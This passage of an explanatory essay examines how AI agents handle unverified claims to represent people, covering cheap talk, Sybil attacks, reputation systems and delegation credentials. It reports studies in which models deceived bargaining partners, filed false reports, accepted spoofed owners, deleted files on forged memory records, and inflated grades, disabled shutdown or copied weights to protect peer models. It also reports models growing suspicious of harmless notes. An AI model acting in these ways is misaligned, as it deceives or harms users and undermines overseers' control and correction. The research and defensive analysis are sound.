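Both rewards apply when the agent finishes its work. Alamdari and colleagues suggest the first for avoiding rare disasters and base the second on the idea that a society should be judged by how its worst-off member fares. But either reward makes it easier for one liar to control the outcome.

To see by how much, suppose an agent can leave a key in a near place or a far one. Nine real people each lose 10 points if it chooses the near place and 20 if it chooses the far one. A proxy then says that its principal will lose a large amount if the key goes in the near place and nothing if it goes in the far place. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is true, and that otherwise nobody is behind the claim. Every caring coefficient is 1, and the agent's own walking costs are the same either way. To move the key, the proxy has to claim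 a loss of more than:

- 90,000 points if the agent adds up everyone's expected prospects, because the far place costs the nine people 90 extra points and the agent discounts the claim a thousandfold;
- 20,000 points if the agent protects the party with the worst expected prospects, because the discounted claim only has to exceed the 20 points that each real person would lose in the far place;
- 20 points if the agent protects against the worst value that has any chance of being correct.

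Under the last reward, even a claim with a one-in-a-million chance of being true counts as much as a certain one, so a barely credible claimant can decide the result by reporting the lowest value. The reward based on expected prospects does give doubtful claims less weight, but a claimant can make up for this by exaggerating.

Having more honest people around doesn't help either. With 900 real people instead of nine, a liar would have to claim 9 million points to sway the sum, but the other two figures would stay the same. Repeating a false claim, however, has no extra effect on the worst-case rewards, because ten copies of the lowest value are no lower than one. An adversary facing an agent with such a reward needs only one account and a claim of a bad enough outcome.

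Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers, has a similar weakness. One version, MaxMin-RLHF, tries to do as well as possible for the least satisfied rater. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under this method. The paper also proves that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, destroy almost all the value of another method, Pessimistic Social Welfare.

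### When talk is cheap

Claims can be informative even when making them has no direct downside for the sender. People exchange reliable information this way all the time. Economists call such messages "cheap talk", and Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out when they can be informative in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver's response affects them both. The sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and in general, the more similar their preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

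A proxy asks for time on a shared computer. Its principal needs anywhere from 0 to 100 minutes, all equally likely. The relying agent wants to give exactly what the principal needs, but the proxy wants 10 minutes more, and it considers getting too much as bad as getting too little. The agent can't trust exact figures, since a proxy whose principal needs 40 minutes would ask for 50. But a cruder message can work. Proxies could say "small" if the need is below 30 minutes and "large" otherwise, and the agent could give the average need in each group, 15 or 65 minutes. A proxy whose principal needs exactly 30 minutes wants 40, which is midway between the two, so it has no preference. Proxies with needs below 30 do better with "small" and those with needs above 30 do better with "large", so none of them gains by lying.

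If proxies want 25 or more extra minutes, they all prefer to say "large". The agent then learns nothing from the message and might as well ignore it and give everyone 50 minutes.

A proxy that has invented its principal is a more extreme case, because it wants as much as it can get and does not have to report to anyone. It shares no interests with the relying agent. Words alone can still carry information if most proxies are honest or want only slightly more than they should have. But if genuine and false claimants both benefit from saying the same thing, the relying agent cannot tell them apart by their words alone.

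In practice, claims are not quite free, because a proxy has to send messages, pay for computing and perhaps register an account. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the sender also communicate in a way that penalizes lying. As the penalty becomes small, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk. A small fee therefore makes only a small difference, as it did in the key illustration. To deter a lie, the fee or penalty has to be comparable to what the liar could gain.

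### Where the adversaries come from

Even if few people would bother to lie, an AI agent can learn to mislead because doing so earns it more reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to maximize its own reward in a bargaining game against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they held fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit its opponent. It sometimes misstated which player had the stronger hand and used this to propose a split in its own favour.

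The larger model was vulnerable partly because it could not adapt. When the researchers trained the same kind of learner against agents that cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against cheats, the learner could not exploit them and learned to cooperate instead.

Models can also learn to lie from training on something unrelated. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, trained models on bad advice and insecure code, then placed them in three simulated settings with better-behaved agents. The agents competed for attention on social media, for users of a chatbot service, or for fish in a shared lake. They could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report immediately removed the accused agent.

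In the social media and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. As a result, the well-behaved agents disappeared almost as quickly as the others. In the fishing game, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that an agent in that game benefits from removing whoever is overfishing, whereas in the other settings it benefits from removing any rival. This fits Sobel and Crawford's result, since the reports were more reliable when the reporters' interests matched the system's.

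Half the agents in these simulations were bad by design, so the results don't indicate how common such agents are elsewhere. The number of adversaries also isn't fixed, so a designer can't measure it in advance. Friedman and Resnick (2001) point out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a system that is easy to disrupt may attract people who want to disrupt it. A relying agent that meets few liars today may meet more once others learn that lying to it works.

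### Penalties and new names

Penalties for false claims would give agents a reason not to lie. Ye and Steinhardt found that penalties can work, although the simplest ones backfired. Their better mechanisms keep a reliability score for each agent over time and lower it by a larger amount for each further false report, so they penalize a single mistake lightly and repeated lying heavily. When both removed bad agents at the same rate, the best mechanism removed good agents half as often as the simple one.

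Such a score requires someone to discover which statements were false. A relying agent that gives up a clinic appointment for an invented patient may never find out. Competitors could also abuse the penalties by accusing an honest proxy of inventing its principal. In these simulations, a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the game, but outside them it might come back under another name.

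Friedman and Resnick give the example of a woman on the early internet who joined a support group for people with eating disorders. She claimed to have one, as well as an abusive boyfriend, and received sympathy until the members found her out. She moved on to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her. She was last heard from in another group, apparently dying of AIDS.

One mathematical model of the problem is a game in which randomly paired players choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. When players cannot change their names, everyone can agree to punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and cooperation is nearly complete. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can take a new one and look exactly like an honest newcomer.

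The players can still keep cheating in check by requiring newcomers to cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them. A good name then becomes worth keeping, because anyone who abandons it has to start again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced in each round, average payoffs in a large population are about 95% of those under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better.

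A considerate agent could protect unfamiliar proxies less than those with a good record, but newcomers would lose out. The average loss in the game is small, but in other settings it may be much larger and fall on people who need help immediately. In the key illustration, a newcomer who is refused the key loses 90 points. Suspicion also drives honest people away. A girl who said she was 15 deceived an online group of about 400 people with critically ill or formerly ill babies. Members then agreed to submit information so that a coordinator could verify that they were parents. Some newcomers found the atmosphere off-putting, and many existing members stopped posting.

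Friedman and Resnick also consider charging a fee for each name. This avoids the need to mistreat newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poorer person who would have behaved well. They prefer anonymous identifiers that each person can get only once.

### Many names at the same time

Dues work against someone who uses one name after another, but less well against someone who uses thousands at once. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents vote on the contents of a shared knowledge base and new accounts start with a very low weight. An adversary's influence from new accounts is that starting weight multiplied by the number of accounts. If a new proxy gets a hundredth of the normal weight, a hundred new proxies together have the weight of one normal account. Since creating an agent costs almost nothing, an adversary can add enough of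 them to outweigh the established members.

A relying agent might try to check for itself that the accounts belong to different parties. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows why this is hard without a trusted authority to certify identities. The only direct way for two accounts to prove they are distinct is to do something together that one party could not do alone, such as solve two difficult puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. But a party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. If the agent doesn't test all the accounts at the same time, even a single machine can solve the puzzles one after another and acquire any number of identities.

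Asking accepted accounts to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If three vouchers are enough, three dishonest participants can vouch for as many invented ones as they like. Even one weak attacker can exploit honest vouchers who check newcomers at different times, by using the same machine to pass as a different participant with each group. If there are 60 honest vouchers and a newcomer needs three, the attacker can obtain 20 identities. Douceur concludes that large systems without a central authority cannot realistically meet the conditions needed to rule out such attacks.

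A relying agent might instead be able to make its decisions in a way that gives nobody a reason to pose as several people. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies whether this is possible in auctions that sell several items at once. It starts from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which gives the items to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner for the loss that its presence causes the others. If each bidder has only one name, nobody can do better than to bid truthfully, so nobody gains by inflating a claim.

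But it can fail when one bidder uses several names. Suppose one bidder values each of two items at 7, and another wants only the pair, which she values at 12. Under a single name, the first bidder wins both items and pays 12, the value his rival loses. Now suppose he enters as two bidders who each want one item, valued at 7. If either stayed away, the rival would win the pair, worth 12 to her. With both present, the other false bidder wins an item worth 7. Each false bidder therefore pays the difference, 12 − 7 = 5, and the man gets both items for 10 instead of 12.

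Yokoo and colleagues call a mechanism "false-name-proof" if bidding truthfully under one name is always the best strategy. They prove that no auction of this kind can both be false-name-proof and always give the items to those who value them most. By analogy, an agent that wants to protect whoever has the most at stake may have to give up some accuracy to stop people from multiplying their claims. The conflict doesn't arise when the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last, because false names then bring no advantage in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

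### How far reputation can help

Perhaps the best reply to the whole argument is that agents can remember how proxies behaved and share what they know. In simulations reported in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), AI agents that exchanged gossip gradually stopped cooperating with a member who kept taking advantage of them. Researchers then added two attackers who never cooperated, praised each other and spread lies about everyone else. With most of the language models tested, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because the more capable models compared different reports and discounted the false ones. But a determined adversary can create far more than two accounts.

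ERC-8004, a public reputation system for AI agents launched in January 2026, gives agents identities on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and lets clients post ratings of the agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains. They identified between 59% and 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated Sybil activity, in which one party poses as many. Removing these reviewers' feedback left 16% of the rated agents on one blockchain, and 78% and 87% on the others, with no valid feedback. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

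These ratings mostly concern the quality of a service, not whether an agent acts for a real person. But they show that a reputation isn't automatically hard to fake. For example, the system forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around that with a second account.

Better rating systems can make lying too expensive to be cheap talk. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate a provider's rating from chains of past payments that connect it to a buyer's trusted network. Using 66 million payments by AI agents, they simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulation cost the attackers 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers with similar histories. However, the method can only assess providers with past payments, and a person's assistant that asks for a favour may have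 none.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) contains the strongest theoretical result. Christiano imagines a community whose members regularly have the chance to do one another favours. A favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives the recipient slightly more than that on average, but it often gives nothing, so an unlucky favour is hard to tell from one that never took place. As results come in, Christiano's protocol adjusts how readily each pair of members interacts, and it uses a kind of currency to track who owes favours. Honest members do nearly as well as if they had known from the start who was honest and had dealt only with one another. This holds even if most members are dishonest and work together.

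Under Christiano's guarantee, each dishonest account can still add a loss of up to the order of k^(2/3) to the community's total, where k is the average number of interactions per member. When k becomes eight times larger, this limit grows only fourfold while the benefits of cooperation grow eightfold, so the honest members gain more than they lose in the long run. Christiano also proves that under any protocol, a dishonest account can cause a loss of at least the order of √k, because honest members need that much experience to recognize it. His protocol requires members to prove that their messages come from the same account as before, but it does not limit how many accounts a person has, so an adversary who can create accounts freely can keep adding to the loss.

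Christiano's protocol also relies on members getting something back. Agents in the community do favours because honest members will return them, and the protocol learns from the benefits that members report. A considerate agent protects people because of what they stand to lose, whether or not they can repay it. If a patient's assistant asks for one clinic appointment and never comes back, the patient has no track record and no way to return the favour.

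## How AI agents respond to unverified claims about identity

When a proxy has no track record, a relying agent has little to judge it by except its message. Most current AI agents run on large language models, and several 2026 studies measure how these models respond to unproven claims of identity. Most of the studies test whether a model obeys or trusts an impostor, and a few test whether it protects another party.

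### Correct doubts that disappear

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of working agents. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and each had a human owner. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". Ash noticed that the account still had the same user ID, which does not change with the display name, and refused again.

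But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. It could not see the earlier conversation from that channel, and it did not check the ID. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access.

This is a single case from an exploratory exercise, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not with a stranger's proxy, since the agent has no ID on file for the stranger. An agent that caught a proxy inventing a patient could believe the same proxy the next day, unless it kept a record it could consult in every conversation.

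An AI agent can also correctly doubt a claim and then stop doubting it within the same conversation. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2) that the user had helped to develop them. All five declined to take the user's word for it. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the claim by the answers. The answers drew on public documentation and general engineering knowledge, without any employee record or other credential to support them.

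Claude refused to set a test because it had nothing reliable to check the answers against. ChatGPT set one, but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama set a test, graded it and accepted the user as a developer.

Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether this verdict gave the user any new permissions, and both said it did not. Their answers describe what they would do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. Llama went on to claim that it could see hidden details of the system it was running on, some of which were wrong, but it still refused to reveal passwords and similar secrets. Abbas and Xu do not say how many times they repeated each conversation, so their results don't give a failure rate.

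Withholding new permissions gives a considerate agent less protection against false claims. Software outside the model can enforce permissions, so a model that believes an impostor may still be unable to open a locked file. But a considerate agent needs no new permission to give up a clinic appointment it holds, and can do so as soon as it believes the impostor's claim to represent a patient.

Questioning the proxy would also be a poor check on whether the patient exists. A relying agent may have no information about the patient to compare the answers with, whereas a model has some information about how developers build models. A proxy that has made up a patient can also make up her symptoms and date of birth, and any consistent answers would pass.

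### Authority, reasons and rules

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) is the largest of these studies. Leong published it in August and corrected it in October, withdrawing the first version's main interpretations. The test agent manages files and has a tool for deleting them. Its memory contains a record with an instruction to preserve a directory, and a forged record that claims official authority and has an instruction to delete the same directory. The deletion is simulated, and Leong counts how often the agent calls the deletion tool.

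The study covered 46 endpoints, which are addresses through which a program reaches a model, and obtained measurements for 45. The rate of attempted deletion ranged from zero to 100%. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried to delete the files in all 150 of their trials. Anthropic's models never did so in more than 2,400 trials under standard conditions. Newer models tended to resist better than older ones from the same company.

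The false claim of authority explains only some of the deletions. When Leong removed it from the forged record, GPT-4.1-mini stopped deleting, but GPT-5.1 still deleted in 36% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62%. The zero deletion rate for Anthropic's models also depended on the message, since a differently constructed one led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete in 69.3% of trials.

These figures come from one wording of the false claim. Leong also tried 50 wordings on 29 endpoints, and the average then depended on what counted as a failure:

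- 1.21% if the agent had to name the protected directory itself when it called the tool;
- 12.9% if naming a folder that contains the directory also counted;
- 20.2% if any call to the tool counted.

Leong set the first rule in advance and chose the second after seeing the data. The second still fits the purpose of the preservation record better, because deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. Leong chose the endpoints because they were available, so none of these averages describes AI agents in general.

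Another of Leong's tests is closer to an ordinary proxy claim. The memory contained a casual request to delete a directory from a colleague, who claimed no authority but explained that it held old scratch files. All ten endpoints tested carried out the request, in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them, including both Claude models, did so more often than they obeyed a forged record. Agreeing was not necessarily a mistake, since no rule forbade the deletion and there was no recorded request to preserve the files, but the agents acted on a stranger's explanation without checking it.

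A reason was much less effective when a rule forbade the action. In a further test on three models, the agent's instructions forbade deletion, its user asked for a deletion anyway, and only the record in the agent's memory varied. A record giving a reason for the deletion led to no deletions in 150 trials. A record of the same length, claiming that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, led to 53 deletions, 50 of them by GPT-4.1-mini and none by GPT-5.5.

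A considerate agent that gives up an appointment usually breaks no rule, so a false proxy may not need to claim any authority. A plausible reason may be enough. Anthropic's models made no deletions in more than 2,400 trials, which shows that they resisted one kind of false order but is little evidence of how they would treat a polite request on behalf of an invented patient.

One possible defence is to tell the agent to look for false claims before it acts. Leong tried this on the ten endpoints with forged records. Eight of them deleted files at least some of the time without the instruction, and three did with one version of it. But the same instruction made some models suspicious of a harmless maintenance note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the note in all 150 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 101.

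Leong's scoring counts a response as suspicious if it calls a record unverifiable, so these models were not necessarily wrong about the note. But an assistant that really represents a patient may be just as hard to verify as one that falsely claims to, so an agent this suspicious could turn away both.

### Labels and signatures

Agents also use displayed identities to decide which other agents to trust. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called TRUSTFORK. In each task, an orchestrator agent delegates work to up to four subagents, one of which has a harmful or careless goal. The orchestrator sees labels, some of them false, that may give each subagent's model, its tier, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The benchmark has 1,890 tasks, and Mao and colleagues collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 agent systems.

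The orchestrator obtained a response from the risky subagent in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on the final action was smaller, as the risky response determined it in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the examples Mao and colleagues describe, the models behind the labels sometimes changed as well, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

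When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it 72.0% of the time on average. Even GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the eight orchestrators tested in the main software environment, acted on the risky response 48.6% of the time.

Proving that the labels were genuine did not help much either. Mao and colleagues tested this with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three software environments, and scored the harm remaining at the end of each task. With proof, the harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one environment and from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and barely changed in the third (16.7 to 16.9). They attribute this to proof making a label more credible, even though the label only identifies the model and does not show whether its advice is safe. Hiding the labels improved most of their measures, but the final harm still rose slightly in two of the three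 environments.

A valid signature can mislead an agent in a similar way. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), a coding agent chooses between two software packages. The publisher of one package has put a false statement about its competitor in the package's description. The description contains no instruction, and the publisher uses its real account. ("Standing" in the title means being entitled to speak about a subject, and has nothing to do with a claim to protection.)

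The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 test pairs. It also did so in all 72 when the descriptions were clearly attributed to their publishers, and in 69 when the false description carried a valid signature. In half of its replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the statement, although the signature showed only who had published the package. Across thirteen other agents, the false statement succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%.

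As with a spoofed proxy claim, the agent in Louck and colleagues' tests reasons from a false fact supplied by an interested party, rather than following an outsider's order. By analogy, an agent that relies on a signature showing which company made the robot at Alice's gate could come to believe what the robot says about her flowers. But the tests concern whom an agent does business with, and nobody in them asks the agent to give something up for another person's sake.

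### Protection with no person behind it

The clearest evidence that models protect other AI agents comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Potter and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They told each of eight models about its past interactions with another AI model, the peer, and then gave it an ordinary task that would lead to the peer's shutdown or the loss of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In one task, the model graded the peer's work, and a failing grade meant the peer would be shut down.

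All eight models protected the peer in some runs, though nobody had told them to. They inflated the peer's grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. They protected cooperative peers most, at rates of up to 99%, but also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative.

The standard scenarios mention no human principal for the peer. The supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later paper by the same team, gives their full text. The model reads a memory file describing 47 rounds of games with the peer, ending with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The file doesn't mention anyone who relies on the peer. The humans in the scenarios are the user and staff of the company that set the task, so a model that protects the peer is acting against their instructions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on the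 peer's weights file so that it would qualify for transfer to a safe server. Its stated reasons were the peer's high trust score and their long cooperation.

The past games were fictional, and the memory file was the models' only evidence of them. Leong's experiments show that some agents act on forged records in their memory, so an adversary who could write to an agent's memory might win protection by inventing a friendship, without having to invent a person.

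Prompts can exaggerate this kind of behaviour. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers almost eliminated scheming for self-preservation in other tests by removing language that stressed the model's goal. Song, who worked on the peer experiments, told Fortune that their prompts had no such language. However, the standard prompt did tell the model that it needed no permission and should keep working until it had finished. The later paper therefore includes an experiment without that text.

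*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested whether models protect their peers out of loyalty to AI, in which case they should protect humans less. It replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and found no significant difference between the human and AI versions across four models. This suggests that the behaviour is not specific to AI peers, though it does not prove that the two effects are equal. However, the model was grading the employee's own work, so it did not have to rely on another agent to know that someone would suffer.

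The later paper by Potter's team also includes a human, Sarah Chen, whom the memory file describes as just as trustworthy as the peer. The model has room to save either the peer's weights or Chen's files, such as her research data or visa documents, so her interests compete with the peer's. A proxy claim, for example that the peer is the assistant handling her visa application, would make her interests a reason to protect the peer.

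In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a real person won large concessions from an agent, Ash. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologized and offered to remove the name, but Alex rejected this and each later offer as not enough. Ash eventually removed all the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and refused to respond to other users. It refused to delete its whole memory, and it agreed to stay as soon as its owner intervened.

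Alex had a genuine complaint, but the concessions went far beyond what was needed to put it right, so the case partly resembles an inflated claim. People outside the dispute also lost the use of the agent, much as Bob had to take a detour because of Alice's flowers. But Alex was present and spoke for themselves, whereas a false proxy would describe the distress of someone the agent could not question.

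### A direct test

These experiments show separately that some models accept false identities, act on unverified reasons, read too much into signatures and protect others without instructions. A false claim to represent a human could exploit all of these tendencies at once. But the rates come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be combined to estimate how often agents would defer to an invented person.

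A limited search of recent research papers found no experiment that directly measures how AI agents respond to unverified claims about identity, though one may exist. Two benchmarks are related, but they test an agent's relationship with its own user. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models decide whether a user's instruction authorises a proposed action, or whether they should ask for permission, ask for more information, or refuse. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within what their user has authorised, using a simulated user who answers questions but does not supervise.

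A direct test could use a clinic's booking system. The model under test holds a morning appointment for its user, who has said that an afternoon one would be slightly less convenient and has left the choice to the model. Another agent asks for the morning appointment. Giving it up causes the user the same slight inconvenience in every run and never requires the model to disobey. The test therefore avoids the question of whether a claim to represent a human should ever count against a shutdown.

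The experimenters would then vary three parts of the other agent's message:

- whom it claims to act for: nobody in particular, one patient, or ten patients who need to be seen together;
- what they stand to lose: an hour's wait, or treatment that cannot be delayed;
- what proof it offers: none, a valid signature showing only which company made the agent, or a signed authorisation from the patient.

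Messages that name nobody would still state a need, such as for a morning appointment, but could not include a patient's authorisation. Otherwise, the messages should be as similar in length and tone as possible. Leong's results suggest using many wordings, because a single one can give a very misleading rate. The experimenters should also decide in advance what counts as giving way, for instance whether it includes offering a different appointment.

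The most important comparison is between a message that names nobody and one that names a patient without proof. The difference is what an adversary gains by inventing a person. The table shows how often three imaginary models might give up the appointment:

| | Names nobody | Names a patient, no proof | Names a patient, signed authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% | 70% |
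| Model C | 20% | 25% | 70% |

Model A gives an adversary no reason to invent a patient, but it does not help real patients. Model B helps real patients, but inventing one raises an adversary's chance of success by 50 percentage points. With Model C, inventing one raises that chance by only 5 points, and a real patient who can prove her agent's appointment gets help 70% of the time. Model A would score best on a test that counted only concessions to false claims.

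An unproven claim can read the same whether it is true or false, so Model B's 70% applies to both liars and honest proxies, and the experimenters don't need separate runs for each. The difference between two rates has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points with 100 independent runs for each rate, and up to about 7 with 400.

The other comparisons would show whether exaggeration works. If a model yields more often when an unproven claim mentions urgent treatment, an adversary has a reason to mention it. If adding the software company's signature has the same effect, the model is treating proof of who made the agent as evidence about the patient. Even the patient's authorisation would not show how urgently she needs treatment. Further runs could compare one agent speaking for ten patients with ten agents speaking for one each, to test whether splitting a claim makes it more effective.

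The model should also be able to ask for proof or look the patient up, and the experimenters should record when it does, since checking may be better than giving way or refusing. Checking requires a realistic setting. When Potter's team tested peer protection with ordinary command-line tools, agents discovered in 16 runs that the supposed weights file was almost entirely zeros. A clinic with no other patients or past appointments might look just as artificial to a model that decided to check.

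## Credentials that show a person delegated a task to an agent

In the clinic test, one version of the message comes with a delegation credential from the patient. A delegation credential is a signed, checkable record that a principal authorised a particular agent to do particular things. It can show who appointed the agent, for what purpose and until when. Without one, an agent that receives such a message has to take these details on trust.

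Many agents have no such record and simply log in as the person they act for. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a shopping agent that collects the customer's password and one-time code, so the site sees an ordinary human login. If an order goes wrong, the site's logs show that the customer placed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September 2026 and complained, among other things, that Muse did not identify itself as an agent. Borrowed passwords are even less useful to a relying agent, because a proxy cannot safely show a stranger its principal's password to prove whom it represents.

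### Signatures, tokens and issuers

A digital signature uses two matching numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but the message may be false. The coding agent that Louck and colleagues tested often overlooked that possibility.

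A token is a small data file that a program presents with a request, and its issuer is whoever created and signed it. For example, when someone logs in to a shop through a Google account, Google issues a token that identifies the account to the shop. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. Other tokens work only if the sender can also sign with a particular private key, so stealing the token is not enough to use it.

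Signatures can also tie records together through a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Nobody can realistically make a different file with the same hash, so if Alice signs a note that contains a contract's hash, her signature also covers that exact contract.

### Three records for one request

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a person appointed an agent, by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that websites already use widely. OAuth lets one service act on a person's behalf at another, as when a calendar app reads her itinerary from an airline, even while she is offline. OpenID Connect adds a token with information about who she is.

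Suppose Priya wants the last free room at a guesthouse but won't know until 6 p.m. whether she can get the day off work. Omar's agent is about to book the same room. Omar would be almost as happy at the hotel next door, so Priya's travel assistant asks his agent to leave the room open until six. Under South and colleagues' design, the assistant would bring three records:

- **The user's ID token** contains information about Priya. Her identity provider, such as the company that runs her email account, signs it after she logs in.
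- **The agent-ID token** identifies the assistant. It may contain little more than a unique identifier, or it may describe the software's abilities and limits. Priya registers the assistant with her identity provider, or the company that supplies the assistant does so automatically.
- **The delegation token** shows that Priya appointed this assistant. She signs it herself. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes, and lists what the assistant may do. It also gives an expiry time or an address where others can find out whether she has cancelled it.

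Omar's agent checks that a provider it trusts signed Priya's ID token and that the agent-ID token is genuine. It then checks that Priya signed the delegation token and that its references match the other two tokens. Finally, it checks that the request is on the list of permitted actions and that the permission is still in force. Omar's agent also needs a reliable way to tell which public key is Priya's, because otherwise anyone could make a pair of keys and sign in her name.

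The table shows which check would catch each kind of spoofed claim.

| False claim | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Priya does not exist | The provider's signature, if the provider makes sure its users are real |
| Unauthorised | A bot uses Priya's name without asking her | Her signature on the delegation token |
| Overextended | She wants one room and the assistant asks for six | The list of permitted actions |
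| Expired | She dismissed the assistant yesterday | The expiry time or the cancellation record |
| Inflated | The assistant says she will miss a wedding, but she is going on holiday | None |
| Multiplied | Three of her assistants each ask for a room for "a traveller" | A match between the ID tokens, if all three use the same account |

A provider can protect users' privacy by giving each recipient a different identifier for the same person, an option South and colleagues mention. Omar's agent would still notice that two assistants act for one account, but it could not compare identifiers with other agents to learn whom else Priya's assistants had asked. Priya could also open a second account, so some designs add proof that each user is a distinct human.

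Checking an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones works only if the list is precise. South and colleagues warn that software can interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently from one situation to the next. They propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. A rule allowing one dental appointment would have stopped the assistant that reserved every Tuesday morning for a year. But people who receive too many requests for approval tend to stop reading them, so a user may miss a mistake in the translation and sign a permission she never wanted to give.

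### Mandates for purchases

South and colleagues' delegation token can cover almost any task. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases, but it ties the permission to much more specific terms. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed permission, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

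If the user is present, she approves the exact order on a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved. If she will be away, she signs an "open" mandate with conditions, such as two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. This mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use it.

Once the agent finds suitable tickets, the merchant signs a record of the order. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate that contains the order's hash. The merchant confirms that the hash matches and that the order meets every condition. AP2 recommends that open mandates last no longer than necessary for the task. In one of its samples, permission to buy gold trainers expires after an hour.

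AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code to carry out these checks, even if the merchant's agent runs on a language model. A plausible message cannot change the result of comparing two hashes, whereas some of the models Abbas and Xu tested reasoned their way to accepting a false identity.

AP2 lets the company that provides an agent sign in place of the user if the merchant has put that company on a list of trusted providers. The merchant then has only the company's word that the user agreed.

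Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, focuses on evidence that the customer agreed. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, explains that it links her to a key, often one that her device protects. It also lets the merchant and her bank see different parts of what she approved.

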